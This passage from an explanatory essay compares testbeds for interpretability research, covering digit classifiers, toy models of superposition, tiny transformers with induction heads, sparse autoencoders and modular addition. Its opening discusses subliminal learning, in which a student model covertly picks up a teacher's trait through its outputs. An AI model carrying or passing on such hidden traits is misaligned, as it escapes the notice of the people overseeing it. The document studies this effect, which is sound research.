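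The effect in language models also depended on the prompt. After one round of training at rank 32, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) used in training. Without that prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. A digit classifier has no system prompt, so experiments on MNIST could not have shown this. Nief and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's models, which showed the original effect most reliably, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning.

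The calculation above does not directly cover their experiments either, because their teacher was an ordinary model with an added instruction. Its weights were unchanged, so Δ was zero. The digit experiment showed that hidden transfer between networks is possible without language. Cloud took it as support for the team's language-model results and as evidence that the phenomenon was general. That conclusion now looks too strong, since the transfer may have different causes in the two experiments.

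### The objection that digits are too easy

The main objection in the comments on Cloud's post is that MNIST is too easy. Logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit, comes close to solving it. The commenter infers that MNIST models often do no interesting cognition. They argue that researchers will wrongly discard good ideas that fail on digits because they need a somewhat harder task, and that many other ideas work only on very easy datasets. The commenter would use MNIST mainly to check that code is not badly broken, since slightly harder datasets require few extra resources.

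Cloud's projects partly support this. Gradient routing needed heavy penalties to produce a split on MNIST, while the story-trained model used a penalty too small to measurably affect its loss. Without penalties, routing on digits would have failed, and a team following the rule strictly would have given up a good idea.

Liminal training raises a similar problem. It is meant to prevent subliminal learning by keeping the student's outputs close to those of the original model early in training. Other researchers had found that it worked on small language models, but when Kitkana and Arora tried it on digits, average accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%. Under Cloud's rule, this result would count against the method. Given the evidence that the causes of subliminal learning differ between the two settings, the result may only show that digits are the wrong place to test the method.

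Cloud also describes using the rule in 2022 to reject a whole research programme, which tried to explain networks by reverse-engineering them from the ground up. He reasoned that a small digit network might predict accurately without containing any satisfyingly interpretable algorithm, decided the same was true of language models, and never pursued the programme. Nanda has since become similarly pessimistic about complete reverse-engineering. But the same reasoning would have discouraged anyone from looking for InceptionV1's curve circuit, and that circuit's main algorithm proved simple enough to write by hand.

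Cloud exempts large areas of research from his argument: work on a particular model, problems that researchers can already study directly with quick feedback, and properties that appear only at scale, such as introspection and the ability to do AI research. He accepts that a language model's ability to converse is useful to the people studying it. He also warns against spending too long on digits, and accepts the story collections TinyStories and SimpleStories as substitutes.

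The advice that remains after these concessions is sensible. Researchers should work out which structure a method depends on and test it first in the smallest setting that has that structure. This supports small testbeds in general but gives no particular reason to choose images, and it undercuts the premise that nothing closer to a language model would be as cheap.

### Whether the experiments needed images

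The networks in the autoencoder and subliminal learning experiments were fully connected, meaning that every neuron in the first layer receives every pixel. Such a network has no information about which pixels are neighbours. It would learn just as well if a researcher shuffled the 784 pixels in the same way for every image, even though a person would see only scattered dots. These experiments used MNIST as a convenient collection of labelled lists of numbers.

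Subliminal learning is the clearest example of research that uses handwritten digits but doesn't depend on them. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a theoretical account of the effect, uses the digit experiment as its basic case, and its student also trains on synthetic data such as random noise. Digits are used only in the teacher's training and the final test. Any other task that a small network can learn would work, as long as the student starts from the teacher's initial weights and can learn from the extra outputs.

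The unlearning experiment needed two groups of examples and models that were quick to train from scratch. Lee and colleagues used arithmetic instead of digits. Their model was slow to train partly because it had 300 million parameters and also learned from ordinary English text. Neither is necessary to show that a matched model relearns faster than its oracle.

Gradient routing is the only case in which pictures helped. Readers can quickly see that the second decoder draws a clear 7 but only a blur for a 3, while a similar failure in text takes longer to recognize. The pictures mainly make the split easier to grasp, since the measured errors already establish it.

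## Toy models of superposition

A toy model is a very small network that researchers train on artificial data to isolate one phenomenon. The best-known one in interpretability grew out of *Zoom In*'s suggestion that superposition explains InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons. Researchers couldn't test the suggestion properly because they had no list of the features that InceptionV1 represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by inventing the features first and then training a network to store them.

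### The model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze these n numbers into a hidden layer of only m numbers and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in the hidden layer that stands for feature i. The network uses the same matrix, transposed, to read the features back out, so the amount of feature j that leaks into output i is the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ. Training minimizes

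L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

Without the ReLU, the network could do no better than keep the m most important features and drop the rest, because any overlap between two directions adds error whatever its sign. The ReLU changes this. Suppose only feature i is active. Its leak into output j then costs

Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ)²,

which is zero whenever the sum inside the brackets is negative. Two features can therefore point in opposite directions at no cost, as long as they are never active together, and a slightly negative offset b also removes small positive leaks. Sparsity matters because it makes joint activity rare.

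In one demonstration, Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of differing importance and two hidden dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the others. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was inactive 90% of the time, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

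### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden unit, and it can be worked out by hand. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and its value is uniform on [0, 1] when active.

One option is to store them in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no offset. The hidden number is then x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, the network recovers both values exactly. If both are active, the larger one comes out too small by the value of the smaller one, and the smaller one comes out as zero. Each output is therefore wrong by the smaller value, and the total squared error is twice its square. The square of the smaller of two uniform numbers averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected error is

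2 × p² × 1/6 = p²/3.

The other option is to store one feature perfectly and always guess the mean of the other, which is p/2. The expected error is then the variance of the neglected feature:

p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

Superposition gives the lower error when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, or p < 4/7. At p = 0.1 the errors are about 0.003 with superposition and 0.031 without it, a roughly ninefold difference. For rare features, the error from dropping one is proportional to p, while the error from superposing them is proportional only to p².

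If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I ≤ 1, the same calculation gives a threshold of p = 4I/(2 + 5I). When I = 0.1, superposition is worthwhile only if p is below 0.16.

The better arrangement changes abruptly at the threshold because the two error formulas cross there. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They varied the sparsity and the second feature's relative importance (from 0.1 to 10), training ten networks at each point. The results fell into three regions, in which the network used its one dimension to represent only the first feature, only the second, or both in superposition.

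Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved the two-feature case without offsets exactly and published the result as a comment on the original paper. For independent features, he found an arrangement the paper had missed, in which both weights are about 1/√2 and the network stores only the average of the two features. Its expected error is also p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the error from storing the features in opposite directions when features are common. He also found that the best weights sometimes shift gradually as sparsity changes, which explains a blurry patch in the original diagram.

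### Geometry and computation

With more features, the arrangements become more elaborate. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and measured the share of a dimension that each feature received:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposed pair scores 1/2. The scores clustered at a few fractions, each matching a regular shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism, which has eight corners in three dimensions. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere settle when they repel one another. The team suspected that these findings were "too elegant to be true" of real networks and at least partly peculiar to the toy.

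Another experiment tested whether a network can compute with superposed features as well as store them. The network had to output the absolute value of each of 100 inputs using 40 hidden ReLU neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative, so it would cover only 20 inputs. When the inputs were sparse enough, the trained networks handled more features than they had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons were dedicated to a single feature, usually an important one, while others were polysemantic. InceptionV1 has the same mixture, which is some evidence that the toy model captures the phenomenon found in real networks.

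### The route to sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues discussed three responses to superposition: build networks without it, find the overlapping directions in an ordinary network after training, or combine the two. The second became the main line of research. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, followed up this work by generating artificial features, mixing them sparsely, and training a sparse autoencoder to recover them. They then turned to real networks, whose true features nobody knew.

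Sparse autoencoders had preliminary success, and by mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using them on models with billions of parameters. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the field repeat this sequence of hypothesis, toy test and practical tool. The toy model deserves only part of the credit, because sparse autoencoders also draw on decades of work in sparse coding, which looks for ways to write data as combinations of a few elements from a large set.

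*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later used the same kind of artificial data to analyse what sparse autoencoders fail to recover from features arranged as in the toy model. In one example, three features share two dimensions, with the second and third in opposite directions. If the true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the hidden layer contains only 0.5 and 0.2. The autoencoder's best solution returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first and the third is missing. True values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same hidden layer, so no tool that reads only this layer could tell the two cases apart. Cui and colleagues show that full recovery is guaranteed only when features are extremely sparse. For other cases, they propose a loss that gives less weight to the more heavily mixed dimensions, which improves recovery.

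*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trains autoencoders on toy features that tend to occur together or to exclude one another, and lets the autoencoders use only a few dictionary entries at a time. When that number is too low, the autoencoder blends correlated features into a single entry. Superposition isn't the cause, because this happens even when the original directions don't overlap.

Developers of newer tools use the toy model in the same way. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) introduces a method that splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into parts that each matter for only a few inputs. The paper extends the toy model by training the network to output fixed random combinations of its ten inputs. Each input's contribution then acts as a small circuit, and the circuits must share weights.

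Testing a method on toy data is more informative when the method fails. Sparse autoencoders rely on activations being sums of a few fixed directions, which is true of the toy data by design. An autoencoder that fails on these data therefore has a serious problem, but one that succeeds may still fail on a network whose features take some other form.

### Later theory

Elhage and colleagues relied mostly on experiments and on calculations for very small cases. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved how much superposition can help in a nearly identical network. To make the proof possible, they dropped the offset, gave every feature equal importance, let active features be negative as well as positive, and replaced the ReLU with an odd power such as t³.

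A network's performance can be measured by how far it reduces the error below that of always answering zero. With d hidden dimensions and features active with probability p, a network without superposition achieves a reduction of order pd. With superposition and the power tᵏ, the reduction is of order pdᵏ, provided that features are sufficiently rare and numerous. For k = 3 and d = 10, this reduction is about a hundred times larger, up to a constant factor. The upper and lower bounds match only for very sparse features, and the best achievable reduction for more common ones remains an open question.

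Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, kept the ReLU and studied large networks with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. They first generalized the two-feature calculation. In any network that stores m features at right angles, adding another feature opposite an existing one removes error proportional to p and adds error proportional to p². Some superposition is therefore always better than none when features are rare and independent.

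But networks do not necessarily store everything. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with almost none, even though all the features had identical statistics. As the researchers widened the hidden layer, the stored fraction rose smoothly until it reached one. The width at which this happens grows roughly as

m* ∼ E log(n/E),

where E is the average number of active features. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the expression comes to about 265, before a constant factor that the theory puts at order one. Below this width, most of the error comes from features that the network has dropped, and a little extra width helps only slightly. Above it, the error comes from interference and falls roughly in proportion to 1/m.

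The overall transition in a large network is continuous, unlike the abrupt changes in the two-feature case. The result also yields a prediction for language models, and Guo and colleagues point to earlier measurements on open language models in which loss fell in inverse proportion to width. These measurements are encouraging, but other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, used the toy model to form a hypothesis and then tested it on small language models. They trained toy networks with 1,000 features and two hidden dimensions on 3 to 40,000 examples. Test error had a 0.98 correlation with a measure of how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the input. They then trained language models in 152 combinations of shape and size, with up to 50 million parameters. Among models of equal size, the correlation was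 at least 0.95 at 10 million parameters and above, but slightly negative at 1 and 1.6 million. A researcher who had tested only the smallest language models would have rejected a relationship that held in both the toy model and the larger language models.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) extend toy models from features to the connections between them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, they study weights that arise because features overlap. They regard these weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining how a model handles one example to explaining its circuits in general.

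### Correlated features

The main criticism of the toy model is that features in its basic version are independent of each other, whereas in real text "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this assumption has led researchers to mistakenly treat interference as noise that a network must always filter out.

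They kept the same small autoencoder and changed its inputs. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, after they removed common function words. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage, with a 1 for present and a 0 for absent. The list of true features was still complete, but the correlations between features now came from real writing.

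In these networks, interference often helped. The network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only active word. In real passages, other words such as the band members' surnames contributed to the output for "Beatles" and improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. The ReLU and a negative offset still suppressed false positives when those other words appeared without "Beatles". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, and related words clustered together. Researchers had already found both patterns in language models, and opposed pairs and pentagons do not explain them.

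Prieto and colleagues also explain when this is likely to happen. Storing d features separately requires directions whose squared lengths total about d, but a total of about m is enough if the features are so strongly correlated that m dimensions capture most of their variation. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, therefore favours the arrangement with the smaller total. In their experiments, clusters of related words appeared in networks with 200 hidden dimensions, weakened at 800, and came back when they added weight decay.

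Defenders of the original model can fairly reply that Elhage and colleagues did study correlated features. They found that the toy network stored such features at right angles when it had room and side by side when it did not, and merged them into one direction when space was tighter still. They also warned that they were far from a full theory of features that differ in frequency or occur together. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge the earlier experiments but note that simple correlated pairs lack the broad shared structure of real text.

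The old account still explains some of the new results. In one network with 800 hidden dimensions, a linear readout was enough to recover the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed the nonlinear filtering that Elhage and colleagues had described. The critics used the same autoencoder, so their criticism applies more to the choice of data than to the testbed.

Correlations also affect whether results repeat from one training run to the next. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared how ten networks arranged six classes in two dimensions. Similarity between runs averaged 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.92 when the correlations spanned all the classes. If real features are strongly correlated, different networks may superpose them in similar ways, which toy data with independent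 features would not reveal.

A deeper version of the criticism is that some features share dimensions for reasons other than lack of space. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where features share dimensions only because there are too few, from structural interference, where they share dimensions because the relationship between them matters. An analysis that treats every feature as a separate direction loses that relationship. The curve manifold that Fel and colleagues found in InceptionV1 may be an example of structural interference. A researcher could add such structure to the artificial data, but would first have to learn from a real network what structure to add.

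### Comparison with image classifiers

The toy model takes very little compute to train. A version with 20 features and five hidden dimensions has 120 parameters and trains in seconds. For some figures, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss, which would be impractical with InceptionV1. The large versions need more compute, since a model with 10,000 features and a width of 1,000 has ten million weights. The experiments are also easy to set up. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI all reproduced the main results, and the OpenAI group reported doing so "with very little fuss".

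The toy model also provides more ground truth than any classifier trained on photographs. The correct output is the input, the list of features is complete, and in the smallest cases a person can derive the best weights by hand. When Gorton studied curve neurons, she had no way to count all the features that her autoencoders missed.

But the toy model is no closer to a language model than to an image classifier. It has no tokens, no attention and, in its basic form, no natural data. Even the Wikipedia version discards word order and doesn't predict anything. Elhage and colleagues motivated their assumptions with examples from both vision and language, noting that most positions in an image contain no dog's head and most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King.

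The toy model's neutrality between images and text does no harm when the question is how features share space in general. Researchers would find the answer more slowly and with less certainty in an image classifier. But the toy model can't show which features a real network has, or whether they are as sparse and separate as the artificial ones. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that its geometry would. To find out, researchers need a network trained on real data, and they must still choose between images and text.

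## Tiny transformers trained on ordinary text

The smallest models that learn from real text and still work like a language model are transformers with one or two layers. Chris Olah, who had led the work on InceptionV1, began to reverse-engineer them with colleagues at Anthropic. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) started with the simplest versions. They left out the blocks of neurons, partly because they had made little progress in understanding neurons in language models. Their models had at most two attention layers, usually with 12 attention heads each. GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, had 96 layers.

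### Where to look and what to copy

An attention head brings information to the current position in a text from that position and earlier ones. Let xⱼ be the vector at position j in the residual stream. The head adds the following to the vector at position i:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ OVxⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(xᵢᵀQᵀKxⱼ).

Q, K, V and O are matrices of learned weights. Q converts the vector at the current position into a query, and K converts the vector at each available position into a key. The better a key matches the query, the higher that position's score. Softmax turns the scores into positive shares, Aᵢⱼ, that add up to one. V and O determine what the head takes from each position and how that changes the vector at the current position.

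Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these matrices act only in pairs. QᵀK, which they called the QK circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to, and OV, the OV circuit, determines what it copies from them. A researcher can therefore study the two separately, for instance by recording a head's attention shares on a text, holding them fixed and examining only what the head copies. With the shares fixed, the output of an attention-only model is essentially a sum of contributions from individual tokens.

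In a one-layer model, the vectors come straight from the tokens, so a researcher can multiply out each circuit into a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. One table shows how strongly "in" attends to an earlier "keep", and the other shows how much attending to "keep" raises the probability of "mind". Together, the two circuits produce the pattern "keep … in mind".

The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because its OV circuit depends only on the earlier word, "keep", and not on whether the current word is "in" or "at".

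By one statistical measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied, making the tokens they attended to more likely to appear again. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding the model to understanding a large database, because the algorithm is no longer a mystery but nobody could hold all the contents in their head.

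### Induction heads

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use information that a head in the first layer has moved. The team's main finding in the two-layer model it analyzed was the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If B followed A earlier, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A.

Suppose the text so far is A B C A, where each letter stands for a token. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity. Each position then contains two pieces of information:

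| Position | Token | Previous token, copied by the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |

In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 computes its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the right-hand column of the table rather than from the tokens themselves. Only position 2 has an A in that column, so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then copies the token at that position, B, which raises the probability that B comes next.

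One layer is not enough, because all the heads in a layer work in parallel from the same vectors. In the first layer, the heads read a vector at position 2 that represents B but contains nothing about the A before it. A one-layer model can attend to the earlier A and make another A more likely, or attend to the earlier B because B often follows A in general. It cannot look up what followed A in this text.

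To test this account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions. The weights were also consistent with the account, because the relevant QK circuits matched identical tokens and the OV circuits copied them.

The team later found a bug in the code behind one diagram. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the real circuit is somewhat more complicated than the minimal one described here.

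### The evidence from larger models

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, called this improvement in-context learning and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They examined 34 transformers, ranging from one-layer models to a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

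In-context learning jumped early in training in every ordinary model with more than one layer. The difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed roughly constant. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability given to the correct token is about one and a half times as high at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same short period. Ordinary one-layer models developed no induction heads and showed little in-context learning.

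This timing could be a coincidence or have a shared cause, so the team also intervened. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at one position with the key at the position before it:

kⱼ′ = skⱼ + (1 − s)kⱼ₋₁,

where the model learns the value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. A single layer can now match the current token against the token before each position, which is what an induction head needs. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before.

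The best evidence came from deleting heads in trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Deleting them also reduced in-context learning in small models with neurons, but there some of the effect might depend on interactions between heads and neurons, which this test can't separate. The team did not run these deletions on its largest models. It also had only about 15 checkpoints for each of them, compared with 200 for each small model, so it could not compare the timing as precisely. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

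| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with neurons | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

They also found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that met the strict definition of an induction head but did more than copy. One attended to the corresponding words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another helped with an invented labelling task by placing about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct category. These selected cases make it plausible that induction heads contribute a lot to large models' behaviour, but they don't show how much.

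The most serious rival explanation is that the jump happens when a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. That would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time, and a large model has room for many more of those other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs that GPT-2 builds some induction heads differently, by copying the position of an earlier A and shifting it forward by one. Larger models therefore show the same behaviour as tiny ones, but may produce it through a different mechanism.

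A later study, *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, accepted that the evidence for induction heads was robust but said that relatively little was known about why a model forms several of them and how they depend on one another.

### Sparse autoencoders and a one-layer model

Attention-only models leave out the blocks of neurons, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with one such block, of 512 neurons, on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They called it "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

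The researchers explicitly chose a one-layer model as a testbed. A small model probably has fewer features, so a small dictionary that takes little compute to train might cover them. The model's size also made it practical to train it for an unusually long time, which they hoped would give cleaner features. With only one layer, each feature affects the output almost directly, so the researchers could easily see which tokens it made more likely. They acknowledged that this direct effect might make their results less likely to hold in deeper models.

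Bricken and colleagues had already tried various methods on toy problems and small MNIST models, but their main demonstration used text. They called toy models with known features "crucial to our early progress".

Let x be the list of 512 neuron activations at one token. The sparse autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b,

where f is the list of feature activations and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The second line is the same sum of dictionary directions that Gorton later fitted to InceptionV1, with the directions as the columns of D. The weights E and offsets c in the first line determine when each feature is active. Training minimizes the average of

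|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. The columns of D have a fixed length of one because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions correspondingly long.

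The team trained each autoencoder on about 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on one with 4,096. Some features stopped activating during training, so the researchers periodically reset them towards inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. The largest autoencoders had about 134 million weights, roughly a thousand times as many as the block of neurons they described, so analysing even a tiny transformer can take a network much larger than the transformer itself.

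One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the transformer worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in this way, so anyone who inspected the model one neuron at a time would have missed the feature.

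### Scoring the features

The training objective does not reward features that people can understand, so the team assessed this separately. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. He gave up to 14 points based on how confident and specific his interpretation was and how well it fitted both the text that activated the feature and the tokens the feature made more likely. The samples covered the full range of activation because the strongest examples alone can mislead. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even form a hypothesis, while the median score for the feature samples was 12.

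This is a large difference, but Jermyn was an author and scored only 162 features and neurons. The team therefore also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write an explanation of each feature and predict from it how strongly the feature would activate on new text. The predictions were considerably better for features than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens a feature would make more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. All these tests left out the 460 features, out of 4,096, that were never or almost never active.

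To test whether the features come from the transformer or only from patterns in the text, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another autoencoder on its activations. This autoencoder found many single-token features, but the team could make little sense of the rest. The richer features therefore seem to depend on what the transformer had learned.

The features also captured much of what the neurons contributed. When the team replaced the neurons' activations with the reconstruction, the transformer kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the neurons provided, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. The remainder may be harder to explain than these percentages suggest, because it probably consists of a very large number of rare features.

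Larger dictionaries also divided features more finely. The smallest had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One responded to letters, one to digits, and the third, which at first made no sense, turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Nobody had been looking for such a feature, which counts in the method's favour. But if features keep splitting as the dictionary grows, it is unclear how many there really are, much as it became unclear how many curve detectors InceptionV1 has.

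The base64 features also had similar directions, apparently because they led to similar predictions. This persuaded the team that the toy model of superposition, in which directions are evenly spread, left out something important.

Neel Nanda repeated the experiments of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model and reported, in a comment published with their work, that the main results seemed to hold up. He also found that more than half of his autoencoder's features were extremely rare, and that almost all of these detected the same direction, which he could not interpret.

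### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Other researchers were testing the same approach on deeper models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) came out around the same time as the one-layer results and grew partly out of experiments on a six-layer transformer. Nobody knew yet whether the method would work on a commercial model. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder with 100 features for each of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, and warned that training it might cost more than training the original model.

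Less than eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. To save computation, they analysed the model's residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than a layer of neurons, at a point halfway through the model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They kept almost the same objective, but let the directions vary in length and multiplied each feature's penalty by the length of its direction.

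On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoders only on text. Other features represented sarcasm, errors in code and deception. Changing a feature's activation changed the model's output in ways that fitted the interpretation of that feature.

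About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million working features in the largest dictionary, although some of the others may be very rare.

The training method carried over with few changes, but one way of checking the results did not. A program can easily detect Arabic script but not sarcasm, so Templeton and colleagues relied more on a language model's ratings of how well each text matched a proposed description. They acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations.

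Later assessments have focused mainly on that problem. The toy-data studies of 2025 showed that an autoencoder's entries can look plausible and still be wrong. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list further failures, including duplicate features, features that change when the autoencoder is retrained with a different random seed, and absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a broader one should cover. They propose evaluating interpretability claims along five dimensions instead of by a single score. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, but readable features are no longer enough to show that the method has worked.

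### Comparison with image classifiers

Tiny transformers have an advantage over convolutional image classifiers as a testbed for language models, because they contain the mechanisms that researchers want to understand. Elhage and colleagues show that any convolution can be rewritten as a set of attention heads that attend to fixed relative positions. InceptionV1 is therefore like a transformer whose heads attend to the same positions whatever the input contains. The position an induction head attends to depends on which tokens match, so InceptionV1 could not contain one.

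The idea of looking for circuits came from work on the image classifier InceptionV1, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that the approach needed to be "significantly rethought" for language models. Once researchers had rethought it for a two-layer transformer, they could look directly for the kind of attention head they had found there in a model with 13 billion parameters. A new method tested on an image classifier would still need to be reworked on a small transformer before being used on a large one.

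These models also take little compute to train compared with other language models, although 100 billion tokens is far more training than a digit classifier needs. Their main weakness is that they can do very little that is impressive. Bricken and colleagues describe their one-layer transformer as "very weak", and its text would not convince a reader for long. InceptionV1, by contrast, can sort photographs into a thousand classes, so explaining how it works means explaining a useful ability.

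This weakness limits which features a researcher can find. The one-layer model had features for places such as Australia and Canada, broadly like some of the neurons in CLIP. But its features for people were narrow, and the team found nothing clearly comparable to CLIP's emotion neurons, so the image model was the richer testbed on this point. Claude 3 Sonnet had features for deception and flattery, but researchers could not have learned from a one-layer model how such features work or even whether they exist. A one-layer model also has only one block of neurons, so researchers can't use it to study how several blocks build up an abstract concept.

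Tiny transformers also provide little ground truth. In the two-layer attention-only model, researchers could trace a mechanism through the weights but had to discover it first. In the one-layer model with neurons, the team kept finding rarer features as it used larger dictionaries, but had no complete list of features to check them against.

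## Small networks trained on algorithmic tasks

Researchers can get more ground truth by training a network on a task with an exact right answer, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list, instead of on text. The network can still be a transformer that takes tokens as input. Researchers can work out in advance which algorithms would solve the task, but they still have to discover which one the network learned.

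### Modular addition

The best-known example is addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign as input, and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Each number is input as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The network has four attention heads, 512 neurons and a little over 225,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

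The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the test pairs, so at first it had only memorized the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose sharply to almost 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed jump, called grokking, in 2022. It was surprising because it came long after the network had fit the training data perfectly.

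Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm from the weights and activations. The network treats each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds the angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network first turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same with b. The attention layer and the neurons combine the two points using the standard identities

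cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The output weights then give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

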